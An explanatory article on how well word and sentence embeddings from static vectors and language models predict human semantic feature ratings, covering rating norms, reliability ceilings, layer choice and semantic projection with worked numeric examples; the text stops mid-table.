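# Decoding human semantic feature ratings from word and sentence embeddings

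## Human ratings, word vectors and what it means to decode one from the other

A semantic feature rating is a number that records how people judge the thing a word names, such as how large an elephant is or how dangerous a wasp is. Psychologists have collected these ratings since the 1950s by asking people for them. An embedding, or word vector, is a long list of numbers that a language model or a simpler, earlier program computes for a word from large amounts of text, without anyone supplying the word's meaning. Simple arithmetic on embeddings recovers many of the human ratings. Researchers call this decoding, and a rating's decodability is how well the arithmetic predicts it for words that were not used to set up the method.

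### Ratings

The idea of measuring meaning on scales owes most to the American psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues at the University of Illinois. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) set out a technique they called the semantic differential. A subject rates a concept, such as "father", by ticking one step on each of several seven-step scales. Each scale runs between opposite adjectives, such as happy and sad, hard and soft, or slow and fast. The middle step means neither or both equally, and the steps on either side mean "slightly", "quite" and "extremely", moving outward.

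The investigators worried that they would choose scales that suited their own theory, so they read forty nouns to about 200 undergraduates and asked for the first adjective that came to mind. They made the most common answers into pairs of opposites and added a few sensory pairs, which gave them fifty scales. Then 100 students rated 20 concepts, including "baby", "tornado" and "feather", on all fifty scales, so each student made a thousand judgements.

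The students' answers overlapped a good deal. Someone who calls a thing kind will usually call it pleasant and clean too. Osgood and his colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that could account for the correlations among many. They found three, which they named evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak, large or small) and activity (fast or slow, active or passive). Evaluation alone accounted for about a third of all the variation in the ratings, and the three together for almost half. The rest was partly noise and partly, they thought, further factors that their sample of scales was too narrow to reveal.

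Size and danger relate to different factors in this scheme. A loading measures how closely a scale follows a factor, from −1 to 1. The large–small scale had a loading of 0.62 on potency and only 0.06 on evaluation, so the students' judgements of size were almost unrelated to whether they thought a thing good. Ferocious–peaceful, the nearest of the fifty scales to danger, had a loading of −0.69 on evaluation and 0.41 on activity. A decoding method that recovered only pleasantness would therefore still put animals in a partly correct order of ferocity, but would do no better than chance on their size.

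Present-day surveys still use these scales but recruit respondents differently. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) relies on a survey of 1,750 people, recruited online to resemble the population of the United States. The survey covered 360 words, and each word had about 24 raters on each scale. The average of their answers is the human rating of the word on that scale, and psychologists call a published set of such averages a set of norms. Some studies ask about only one feature within one category, such as the size of animals or the cost of cities. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of this kind, with 25 raters for each pairing of a category with a feature.

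### Embeddings

Embeddings rest on an observation that linguists made in the same decade: words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Linguists call it the distributional hypothesis. The textbook example in Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, is the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met it, but sees it sautéed with garlic, served over rice and described as having leaves, will guess that it is a green vegetable, because spinach and chard turn up in the same company. (It is water spinach.)

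A program can make the same guess by counting. For every occurrence of a word in a large body of text, it tallies the four words on either side. In Wikipedia, "pie" appears 442 times near "cherry", 5 times near "digital" and 5 times near "information", while "computer" appears 2, 1,670 and 3,325 times. The tallies for each word form its vector. People usually measure how similar two vectors are by their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Using the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Words with the same neighbours have their large entries in the same places, so their vectors point the same way.

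Tallies of this kind run to tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Word2vec produces much shorter vectors, of between 50 and 1,000 numbers, by training a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from random words. When "apricot jam" appears in the text, the program moves the vector for "apricot" a little closer to the vector that represents "jam" as a neighbour, and a little away from those of a few randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". Over billions of words of text, words that occur near the same neighbours end up with similar vectors. GloVe, another widely used method, achieves a similar result using overall statistics of which words occur together. Both produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector.

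One vector per word is crude, because a static embedding has to use the same vector for "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device. A contextual embedding is a vector read from inside a language model while it processes a particular text, so the two uses of "mouse" get different vectors. BERT, an early and much-studied model of this kind, passes the text through 12 successive layers of computation and has a vector of 768 numbers for each piece of text at each layer, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. A word's embedding in such a model therefore depends on both the sentence and the layer. The exception is at the bottom of the model, where a table holds one fixed vector for each word or fragment of a word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* likens this table to the model's lexicon. Kozlowski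 and colleagues studied this table.

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence. A simple way to get one is to average the vectors of the sentence's words. With static word vectors, this gives "the alligator chased the dolphin" and "the dolphin chased the alligator" the same embedding, because they contain the same words. Another way is to train a model to produce sentence embeddings. BERT's training does this in part. BERT puts a special marker before its input and learns to predict, from the marker's vector, whether one sentence really follows another. As a result, that vector tends to carry information about the whole passage.

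Words used in similar ways can have different or even opposite meanings. "Big" and "small" occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors lie close together. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity distinguished synonyms from antonyms poorly. In Pythia, one of the language models it studied, cosine separated the two kinds of pair modestly at the bottom layer and not at all at any layer above it. The difference between "big" and "small" may still be present in the vectors, since cosine measures only overall closeness and could miss it.

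### Directions and linear readouts

Grand and colleagues observe that people place dolphins and alligators close together on a scale of size but far apart on a scale of danger. The cosine between the vectors for "dolphin" and "alligator" is a single number, so it cannot represent both judgments.

We can read a property such as size from a word's vector by finding how far the word lies along a particular direction. Suppose each word's vector has just two numbers, with "dolphin" at (3, 4), "alligator" at (7, 1) and "hedgehog" at (1.4, 0.2). A direction is also a pair of numbers, but it has no starting point. Let (0.6, 0.8) be the direction in which animals get larger and (0.8, −0.6) the direction in which they get more dangerous. A word's position along a direction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, so the dolphin's size is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

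| Word | Vector | Position on size | Position on danger | Cosine with "dolphin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| alligator | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| hedgehog | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

An alligator is the same size as a dolphin but far more dangerous, while a hedgehog is much smaller and nearly as harmless. The words "alligator" and "hedgehog" have the same cosine with "dolphin", so the cosine alone can't show whether an animal differs from a dolphin in danger or in size, even though the vectors contain that information.

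An animal's size is a blend of the two numbers in its vector, not either number alone. The same is true of real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. In *What words can convey*, the McGovern Institute's account of his study, Gabriel Grand says that "we have no idea what any dimension means". It is therefore often worth looking for a direction that represents danger, but usually not for a single entry that does.

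A linear readout turns positions along a direction into predicted ratings. It multiplies each entry of the embedding by a fixed weight, adds the results, and adds a constant:

predicted rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + c

Here x₁ to x_d are the entries of the word's embedding, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and c shifts the prediction onto the raters' scale. Together, the weights are the direction. A step of a given length along it changes the prediction by the same amount wherever the step begins, and a step at right angles to it changes nothing. If people rated medium-sized animals as the best pets, no linear readout of size alone could reproduce the ratings, because its predictions can only rise or only fall as size increases. The weights can come from a pair of opposites, by subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", a method Grand and colleagues call semantic projection,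 or from a regression on the ratings themselves.

In 1957, before anyone had computed a vector from text, Osgood and his colleagues described a concept as a point in a space, each rating scale as a straight line through the middle of the space, and a rating as the place where the point projects onto the line. They derived the points from the ratings, so it was no surprise that the ratings could be recovered from them. Embeddings are computed from text, so their agreement with ratings is an empirical finding.

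### Three claims

A decoded rating can support three different claims about a model. The weakest is that the rating can be predicted, meaning that the readout, applied to the vector for a new word, gives a number close to people's rating. A stronger claim is that the model represents a concept such as danger. This means roughly that something in the vectors stands for danger itself and not just for things that tend to accompany it, though what "stands for" should require is much disputed. A third claim is that the model uses the concept, so that the information affects the words the model produces.

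Successful prediction doesn't establish any of the stronger claims. Suppose the owner of an ice-cream kiosk records how many ice creams she sells each day. A visitor fits a line to a month of her sales and the weather records, and can then estimate the temperature from her ledger fairly well. But the ledger records only sales, so on a cold public holiday with a crowded beach, the estimate will be too high. The visitor's estimates also have no effect on the business, because the owner orders more stock when the freezer is half empty. If she hung a thermometer by the till and never looked at it, the kiosk would contain something that represents temperature, but the thermometer would still have no effect on her orders.

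An embedding might predict human ratings of danger without representing danger. "Alligator" may score high because newspapers print it near "attacked", or because the vectors separate reptiles from mammals and the reptiles on the list are the dangerous ones. Either would give a good correlation with human ratings. Grand and colleagues, who worked mainly with GloVe, conclude that the geometry of the embeddings "explicitly represents" knowledge of this sort, which is a much stronger claim than that the embeddings predict the ratings. Experiments on GloVe can't show whether such knowledge is used, because GloVe is a table of vectors and produces no output for them to influence.

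With a language model, one can test whether the information decoded from a vector affects the output. Kozlowski and colleagues first compared words' positions along 28 directions, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with survey ratings and found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. This is evidence that the vectors predict the ratings, but not that the model uses the information. The researchers then altered the vectors inside the model. In their example, moving "winter" towards the beautiful end of beautiful–ugly shifts the model's answer towards "kind" when it is asked whether it associates winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The change therefore affected an answer about a scale they had not targeted. Such side effects were larger when the two directions were more closely aligned, much as the 1957 students' ratings for good, kind and clean were correlated.

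So a correlation of 0.5 between the danger ratings predicted from a model's vectors and those people gave, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the raters agreed with one another and whether simple word associations would have predicted the ratings equally well. Showing that the model uses information about danger when it writes about alligators also requires changing the vector and checking how the model's text changes.

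## Preparing the ratings and the word vectors

Decoding a feature requires a human rating and a vector for each word. Psychologists have published hundreds of sets of ratings, and a single language model can produce many different vectors for the same word, so a researcher has to choose which ratings and vectors to use before fitting a decoder.

### Kinds of norms

Psychologists gather norms in two main ways. In a property-listing study, participants write down the properties that come to mind for a thing, and the researchers count how many people mentioned each one. For an alligator they might write "has sharp teeth" and "dangerous". Ken McRae and his colleagues published a well-known set of such lists, and a later one by Erin Buchanan and her colleagues covers 4,436 concepts. The method doesn't impose the researchers' own scales, but a missing property is hard to interpret. Few people would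 think to write "small" for a hedgehog, though nearly all of them would agree that it is. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, compared Buchanan's concepts by the properties they shared, but dropped the results from most of their analyses because too many pairs of words had no property in common and therefore no score.

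Rating studies avoid these gaps by asking people the same question about every word, but they usually cover fewer words. *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* points out that most such databases hold hundreds or thousands of words, too few to cover every word in an ordinary text.

The neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and his colleagues took this approach to an extreme, with 65 scales for only 535 words. They chose scales that correspond to known brain systems, such as those for colour, sound and pain. According to *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features*, the first 242 words had about 30 ratings each, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"), on questions such as how much one thinks of a chair as having a fixed location, as on a map. *Demonstrative Reference and Semantic Space* lists all the scales, which include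 Large, Small and Harm. Because Large and Small are separate scales, a word such as "irony", which is on Binder's list, can score low on both, whereas a single scale from small to large would force raters to give it a size.

The Lancaster norms have far more words and fewer scales. In *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) asked 3,500 people how strongly they experience things through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The norms cover 39,707 words, rated from 0 to 5. Most words have little to do with taste, so the average taste rating is only 0.32, and a correlation on that scale depends heavily on a small number of food words.

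*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 words on nine scales, including size, with about 33 raters for each word on each scale. The scales for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), valence (how pleasant it is) and dominance (how much in control it makes one feel) run from 1 to 9, and the other six run from 1 to 7.

The psychNorms collection combines sets like these. Hussain and colleagues screened 3,056 articles and added sets from two existing sources, which gave them 292 norms in 27 categories. Some are measures other than ratings, such as how often a word occurs in newspapers or film subtitles and how long people take to recognise it as a word.

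| Norms | Task | Words | Scales | Raters per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan property lists | List properties | 4,436 | none | varies |
| Binder attributes | Rate 0–6 | 535 | 65 | about 30 (first 242 words) |
| Lancaster | Rate 0–5 | 39,707 | 11 | 18–19 |
| Glasgow | Rate 1–7 or 1–9 | 5,553 | 9 | about 33 |
| psychNorms | Many | varies | 292 | varies |

The name of the size scale in the Glasgow norms can mislead, because the scale covers ideas as well as objects. People rated "castle" and "wealth" as big, and "pocket" and "unique" as small. Words rated as bigger also tended to be more arousing (a correlation of 0.51) and less concrete (−0.41). A readout fitted to all 5,553 words could therefore score quite well by picking up arousal and abstractness, and still fail to rank a hedgehog as smaller than a dolphin. For questions about animal size, Grand and colleagues' animal ratings are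 a better target, though there are far fewer of them.

Words with several meanings cause a different mismatch. If people rating "shell" thought of a seashell but its vector comes from sentences about artillery, the decoder will make an error even if the model represents both meanings well. Scott and colleagues had some participants rate 379 ambiguous words alone and others rate them with a hint, as in "bank (money)" and "bank (river)". The ratings of "shell" alone were mostly, but not always, closer to those of the seashell than to those of the military shell. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* has since provided ratings of ambiguous words in context.

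Researchers should also check which end of a scale is which. In one widely used set of arousal norms, the instructions ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, but the published numbers run the other way. A regression will fit either version equally well because its weights can change sign. A projection onto a line from "calm" to "excited" has a fixed direction, so its correlation with the ratings will be negative if the researcher has the scale backwards.

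### How far raters agree

Two groups of people who rate the same animals for danger won't produce exactly the same averages. To measure how closely they agree, a researcher can divide the raters at random into two halves, average the ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across words. This is the split-half reliability. Suppose twenty people rate five animals from 1 to 5:

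| Animal | First ten raters | Other ten raters | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedgehog | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| dolphin | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| wasp | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| wolf | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| alligator | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The correlation between the two halves is 0.6, and most of the disagreement is about the wasp. A real calculation would use many more words and repeat the random split many times, because the result of a split depends on which raters are in each half.

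The figure of 0.6 describes averages of ten people, but the published rating is an average of all twenty, which is less noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the correlation between the halves, then

reliability of the full average = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75

We can think of each published average as a stable value plus some random noise from the particular people who took part. The reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that comes from the stable values. A perfect predictor would know every stable value but could not know the noise, so its correlation with the published averages would be the square root of the reliability, √0.75, or about 0.87. This is the reliability ceiling. To estimate what a correlation would have been if the ratings had no noise, we divide it by the ceiling:

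corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

A decoder with an observed correlation of 0.5 therefore has a corrected correlation of 0.5 / 0.87, or about 0.58. If the two halves had correlated at only 0.2, the reliability would be 0.33, the ceiling 0.58 and the corrected correlation 0.87, so the decoder would do nearly as well as the ratings allow. If they had correlated at 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.51, and the decoder would miss most of what the raters agreed on. Many studies report R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. The ceiling for R² is the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.75, an R² of 0.25 becomes a corrected R² of 0.33.

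In the example above, a decoder could reach 0.7 without anything being wrong, even though the two halves correlate at only 0.6. The raw split-half correlation is therefore not the ceiling, though people sometimes treat it as one.

The reliability of the ratings has to be calculated on the same words as the score. People agree easily that a whale is bigger than a mouse, but less easily on whether a lion is bigger than a tiger. Agreement is therefore usually higher across a whole vocabulary than within a narrow group, and a ceiling calculated from 5,000 assorted words will be too high for a test on 30 large mammals.

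The published norms mostly have high ceilings. Lynott and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, a related measure that in effect averages over every possible way of splitting the raters. It ranged from 0.85 for actions with the head to 0.96 for taste, which gives ceilings of about 0.92 and 0.98. They excluded raters whose answers on a few test words bore little relation to earlier norms, and some lists with low agreement. Such rules raise the measured agreement by removing people who disagree, but these exclusions came to less than 1% of the ratings. Binder's group used a stricter rule for their first 242 words, rejecting responses that correlated below 0.5 with the average for the word, so any reliability calculated afterward is based only on people who already agree with one another.

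High agreement within a study doesn't guarantee that a second study would get the same ratings. The Glasgow norms combine two word sets, and for the 55 words that appeared in both, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 or more on all nine scales. But when Scott and colleagues compared their ratings with a larger set from American online workers, on the 4,073 words the two had in common, valence correlated at 0.93, dominance at 0.69 and arousal at only 0.62. The two studies used different people and different instructions, and what counts as arousing seems to depend on one or both. A decoder that reached 0.8 on the Glasgow arousal ratings would therefore predict them better than the American ratings do. Part of that success would come from the habits of the Glasgow raters or the wording of their question, not from anything about arousal that people generally agree on. Scott and colleagues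 had no other large set of size ratings to compare with theirs.

Unreliable ratings can also make one feature look harder to decode than another. Hussain and colleagues found that word vectors predicted valence much better than they predicted how fast people read a word aloud. They suggest that differences in reliability may explain part of the gap, but also that reading speed may not depend on meaning. Dividing each R² by the reliability of its norm would help separate the two explanations.

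### Ratings that come from a language model

Language models can rate any word on any scale in a fraction of a second, and some researchers now use these ratings to fill gaps in human norms. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) give instructions for this in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*. When they tested a model on the familiarity of English words, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, which rose to 0.9 after they trained it further on some human ratings. They still recommend using model ratings only to add to human data, and first collecting human ratings for several thousand words if a feature has none. They also warn that many norms are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on the published ratings, in which case good agreement on those words is weak evidence that it will rate new ones well.

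If a decoding study uses ratings from a model instead of people, its score only measures how far two models agree. If the same model supplied both the ratings and the vectors, the score shows that the model's answers are related to its own internal state, which is already expected.

Models and people also disagree more than the familiarity result suggests. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times each, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The average correlations with the human norms were between 0.48 and 0.67. Kriegmair and Wulff then divided the variation in the ratings into variation shared by all the models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and random variation between repeats. The distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9%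 of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for valence to 34% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine.

Averaging repeated ratings from the same model does not remove its odd ratings, because they recur each time. A split-half calculation would count them as reliable, and could therefore produce a noise ceiling near 1 for ratings that agree only moderately with people's.

Model-generated ratings are weak on sensory scales. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, put the questions from the Glasgow and Lancaster studies to eight models and found much lower agreement with human ratings on the Lancaster questions about the senses. People gave "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, gave it 0.01. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones might do better, but generated ratings can be far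 wrong even on an easy word, and one would notice only by looking at human ratings.

### Choosing a vector

The simplest choice is a static embedding, which anyone can download, but static embeddings differ considerably. Hussain and colleagues compared ten sets of text-based vectors, produced by various programs from Wikipedia, Twitter, news and general web text. They calculated the similarity of every pair of words in each set, then checked whether the sets agreed on which pairs were most similar. The average correlation between two sets was 0.41. A result obtained with GloVe vectors might therefore not hold for another static embedding, and running two or three of them takes little extra work.

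A contextual embedding requires more decisions, beginning with what text to supply around the word. The main options are to give the model the word alone, to put every word into the same fixed sentence, or to average the word's vectors across many real sentences. A word alone is quick to process but is an unusual input for a model trained on running text. Real sentences are more natural but may add information of their own. If a corpus mostly mentions wasps with stings, the average vector for "wasp" could reflect the stings in the chosen sentences as well as what the model learned about wasps in training.

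Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, so a single word may also have several vectors at each layer. Llama 3, for example, has one token for "picture" but splits "picnic" into "pic" and "nic". The usual ways to combine the vectors are to average them or keep only the last. The choice matters most in a decoder, a model that reads from left to right and learns to predict the next token. When a decoder computes the vector for "pic", it has not yet reached "nic", so that vector can't reflect the whole word, and averaging mixes it with the later one that can. In an encoder, which takes in the whole text at once, both vectors can reflect the whole word. Rare words tend to have more tokens, so a poor way of combining their vectors will do the most harm to the names of unusual animals.

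### What the choice of vector does to the score

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested how much these choices matter. They took 58 features from psychNorms, each with ratings or measurements for more than 4,600 words, and chose 9,966 words to maximise the overlap between features. The features fall into 17 categories. Ten of the features measure word frequency, and others cover the senses and body parts in the Lancaster norms, valence, arousal, concreteness, the age at which people learn a word, and the time they take to recognise it, but none covers size or danger.

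They used ten models. Five were encoders, including BERT Large and RoBERTa Large, with 24 layers and between about 300 and 570 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other five were decoders with between 14 and 32 billion parameters and up to 64 layers, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. For each word, they read vectors from the input layer and from every layer above it, in three ways:

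- with the word alone, which they call isolated;
- in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", which they call the template;
- in 50 sentences drawn at random from a large collection of web text, averaging the 50 vectors.

If a word had several tokens, they averaged the vectors of the tokens.

For every combination of feature, model, layer and method, they drew 4,000 words at random and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. They fitted it on four fifths of the words and tested it on the rest, rotating until every word had been in a test set, and repeated the procedure ten times with fresh samples. Their main score, selectivity, is R² minus the R² from the same procedure with the ratings shuffled among the words.

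Context improved the decoding of all 58 features. Moving from isolated words to either kind of context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and the median R² by 0.106, a large gain given that neither the model nor the ratings changed. The 50 real sentences did consistently but only slightly better than the template, and Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the difference may not be worth the effort of finding and processing so many sentences.

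The template's success also bears on the worry that real sentences add information of their own. The template uses the same few words for every target, so it can't supply facts such as that wasps sting. Most of the gain must therefore come from the model doing more with a word in a sentence than with the word alone. Any further gain from real sentences could come from this extra processing or from the information they add, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

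The final layer, which many people use by default, never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. In the decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained the best layer in only 0.86% of cases, and selectivity there was on average 0.07 below its peak. A plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, and a vector well suited to predicting what comes after "alligator" may not let a linear readout easily recover facts about alligators. Tikhomirova and Wulff note that the final layer may still contain the information in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

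For encoders, a feature's best layer was near the top of the model much more often when chosen by plain R² than by selectivity. It was in the last fifth of the layers in 29.66% of cases by R² and 7.41% by selectivity.

### What a claim about a layer amounts to

Claims such as "the model encodes danger in layer 20" usually rest on a graph of decoding scores across layers, and the shape of that graph depends on how the researcher extracted the vectors. Isolated words gave graphs with sharper rises and falls, and with peaks in later layers. Words in context gave flatter graphs, with selectivity at 80–90% of its peak over much of the model. The same feature in the same model could therefore appear to sit in one narrow place or to be spread over most of the layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the extraction method had about as large an effect as the choice of model. Among the models, RoBERTa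 Large had broad, even profiles, while Qwen3-32B had a marked peak in the middle and fell off steeply on both sides.

The order of the features was more stable than their exact positions. Frequency and other features of word use peaked in earlier layers, while features of experience and emotion, such as valence and concreteness, peaked later. To compare models with different numbers of layers, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated a centre of mass for each feature. This is the average relative depth of the layers (1 is the final layer), with each layer weighted by its selectivity minus that of the least selective layer. They then compared the order of the 58 features between each pair of models. With averaged contexts, the rank correlation exceeded 0.30 for every pair and 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. Leaving out frequency and the other features that come from text counts made little difference.

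This is fairly good evidence for a common order, but the centre of mass can make small differences look large. Consider a model with four layers and two features:

| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, selectivity | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Feature B, selectivity | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Feature A is easier to decode from the middle layers, while feature B is almost equally easy to decode from every layer. They have the same centre of mass because subtracting the worst layer's score from B's profile leaves only the small differences between layers. Profiles in context are mostly flat, so valence and frequency could both be decodable from nearly every layer even though valence peaks later. The later peak supports a claim about which layers are slightly better for decoding a feature, but not a claim that the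 model represents the feature in particular layers.

The study was also limited to English words. The encoders were much smaller than the decoders and were trained differently, so differences between the two groups may come from size or training rather than design. Many of the features are also correlated. For example, common words are familiar, learned young and recognised quickly, so the early peaks for frequency and these related measures are partly the same finding.

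Based on these results, a template is an easy improvement on the bare word for decoding danger from a model, and the middle layers are a better first guess than the last. But Qwen3-32B has 64 layers plus its input layer, so three extraction methods give 195 scores for a single feature, and the highest will be partly due to luck. The researcher should therefore choose the layer and method on one set of animals and report the score on another.

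## Placing words on a line between two opposites

Setting up semantic projection requires only a few opposites, such as "big" and "small". Human ratings are used only afterwards, to check the result.

### The procedure

The words at the two ends of the scale are the anchor words. Grand and colleagues used three at each end. For size they set "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and for danger they set "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" against "safe", "harmless" and "calm". The procedure has three steps:

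1. Subtract the vector of each low anchor from the vector of each high anchor. Three words at each end give nine difference vectors.
2. Average the nine differences. The result, d, is the semantic axis.
3. Multiply the vector a of each animal by d, entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of d:

score = (a · d) / |d|

The score is the word's scalar projection, its distance along the axis. Dividing by |d| scales every word's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the words' order or the scores' correlation with ratings.

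Step 2 simplifies to subtracting the mean of the low anchors from the mean of the high anchors. This equals the average of the nine differences because each anchor appears in three of them, so the pairing of "big" and "small" words does not matter.

Suppose each word has two numbers and each end of a line has one anchor word. Let "big" be (2, 3) and "small" be (0, 1). The size axis is "big" minus "small", or (2, 2), and its length is √8, or 2.83. If "horse" is (3, 2), its size score is (3 × 2 + 2 × 2) / 2.83 = 3.54. Let "dangerous" be (0, 4) and "safe" be (2, 0). The danger axis is (−2, 4), with length 4.47, and the horse's danger score is (−6 + 8) / 4.47 = 0.45.

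| Word | Vector | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (3, 2) | 3.54 | 0.45 |
| tiger | (1, 4) | 3.54 | 3.13 |
| mouse | (1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.45 |

The horse and the tiger are the same size but have very different levels of danger. The mouse is close to the safe end of this axis, on which "safe" itself scores −0.89 and "dangerous" 3.58. Its negative score doesn't mean that it is less than harmless, because zero is the origin of the vector space, not the middle of the scale. The scores are not on the raters' scale, so researchers compare them with ratings by correlation or rank order.

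### How well the scores match people's ratings

Grand and colleagues tested the method on 52 combinations of a category, such as animals, cities or sports, and a feature, such as size, cost or danger. They had nine categories and 17 features, but many combinations make little sense (sports don't have sizes), so they kept the 56 that seemed natural to them or to a panel of 50 people. They then dropped four, including clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed with one another. Most categories had 50 words, but animals had only 34.

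For each scale, 25 online workers in the United States placed every word on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider's end labels were the anchor words, so 0 on the size scale meant "small, little or tiny". This wording matched the raters' question to the axis as closely as possible, so norms that another group collected with different wording might well agree less with it.

Grand and colleagues used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on about 42 billion tokens of web text. They compared the projections with the average ratings by correlation and by pairwise order consistency, which is the share of word pairs that have the same order in the projections and the ratings. Guessing would give about 50%. A few extreme words can greatly raise a correlation but have much less effect on order consistency, because each word affects only the pairs that contain it.

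The median correlation over the 52 scales was 0.47, and the median order consistency was 65%. The middle half of the correlations ran from 0.21 to 0.65. The highest was 0.94, for first names by gender, and the lowest was −0.15, for cities by cost. The significance test compared the real scores with scores from 10,000 random shuffles of the words on each axis. After correction for multiple tests, 32 of the 52 scales were significant on both measures. Short lists make this test harder to pass. Animals by speed failed with a correlation of 0.36 over 34 animals, while sports by danger passed with 0.38 over 50 sports.

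The results for animals show how much depends on the feature:

| Feature of animals | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| wetness | 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 76% |
| gender | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 73% |
| size | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.80 | 74% |
| danger | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.76 | 70% |
| speed | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.58 | 62% |
| intelligence | 0.08 | −0.26 to 0.42 | 55% |
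| weight | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.42 | 51% |
| loudness | −0.08 | −0.43 to 0.28 | 48% |

The projection did well at ranking the 34 animals by size but no better than chance at ranking them by weight, even though big animals are mostly heavy. This suggests that the score depends on how writers use particular adjectives and not on a general notion of bulk. A word such as "light" would make a poor anchor for weight because it also refers to lamps and pale colours, though Grand and colleagues don't test this explanation.

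Words' positions on the danger and gender lines predicted human ratings in every category rated for those features. For danger, the correlations across six categories ranged from 0.38 for sports to 0.79 for weather. Positions on the cost line did not predict ratings in any of its three categories. Other features worked only for some categories. The correlation for size was 0.70 for mythological creatures but 0.14 for cities, and the correlation for intelligence was 0.65 for first names but 0.08 for animals.

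Disagreement among raters explains little of this variation. A scale's score correlated with its split-half reliability at 0.39, and at only 0.17 when the score was order consistency. Grand and colleagues suggest that people may describe some properties in less consistent words or seldom write about them, so text contains less information about them. They leave these ideas for later work.

They also corrected the scores for noise in the ratings by dividing each scale's correlation by its split-half correlation, which raised the median from 0.47 to 0.52. This overcorrects slightly. The raters agreed very well, with a median split-half correlation of 0.94, so predictions could reach a correlation of at most about 0.98 with the ratings. Dividing 0.47 by 0.98 gives 0.48.

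Their correction to order consistency is harder to defend. They divided the scores by the raters' own consistency, which had a median of 88%, and this raised the median score from 65% to 74%. But the same division would raise the score for pure guessing from 50% to 57%. Measured from 50%, the median projection covers 15 of the 38 points between guessing and the raters' consistency, or about 40%.

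The results varied moderately with the choice of embedding. Among other static embeddings, the median correlation was 0.41 for FastText and 0.33 for word2vec. Among contextual embeddings, it was 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo, an older model.

### Why the scale needs both ends

Subtracting one end of the scale from the other predicts the ratings better than using one end alone. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto the average of the three anchors at only one end, the median correlation with the ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06. The two-ended axis still did significantly better when they used the ratings to pick the better end for each scale, which gave the one-ended method an unfair advantage. An earlier version of the study, *Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), reported each end separately. The median correlation was 0.18 for the end that meant more of the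 feature, such as "large, big, huge", and 0 for the end that meant less.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. Halfway between "big" (2, 3) and "small" (0, 1) lies the point (1, 2). "Big" is this midpoint plus (1, 1), and "small" is the midpoint minus (1, 1). An animal's product with either anchor therefore has two parts, one from the midpoint and one from the difference:

| Word | Product with midpoint (1, 2) | Product with (1, 1) | Product with "big" | Product with "small" |
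|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| tiger | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
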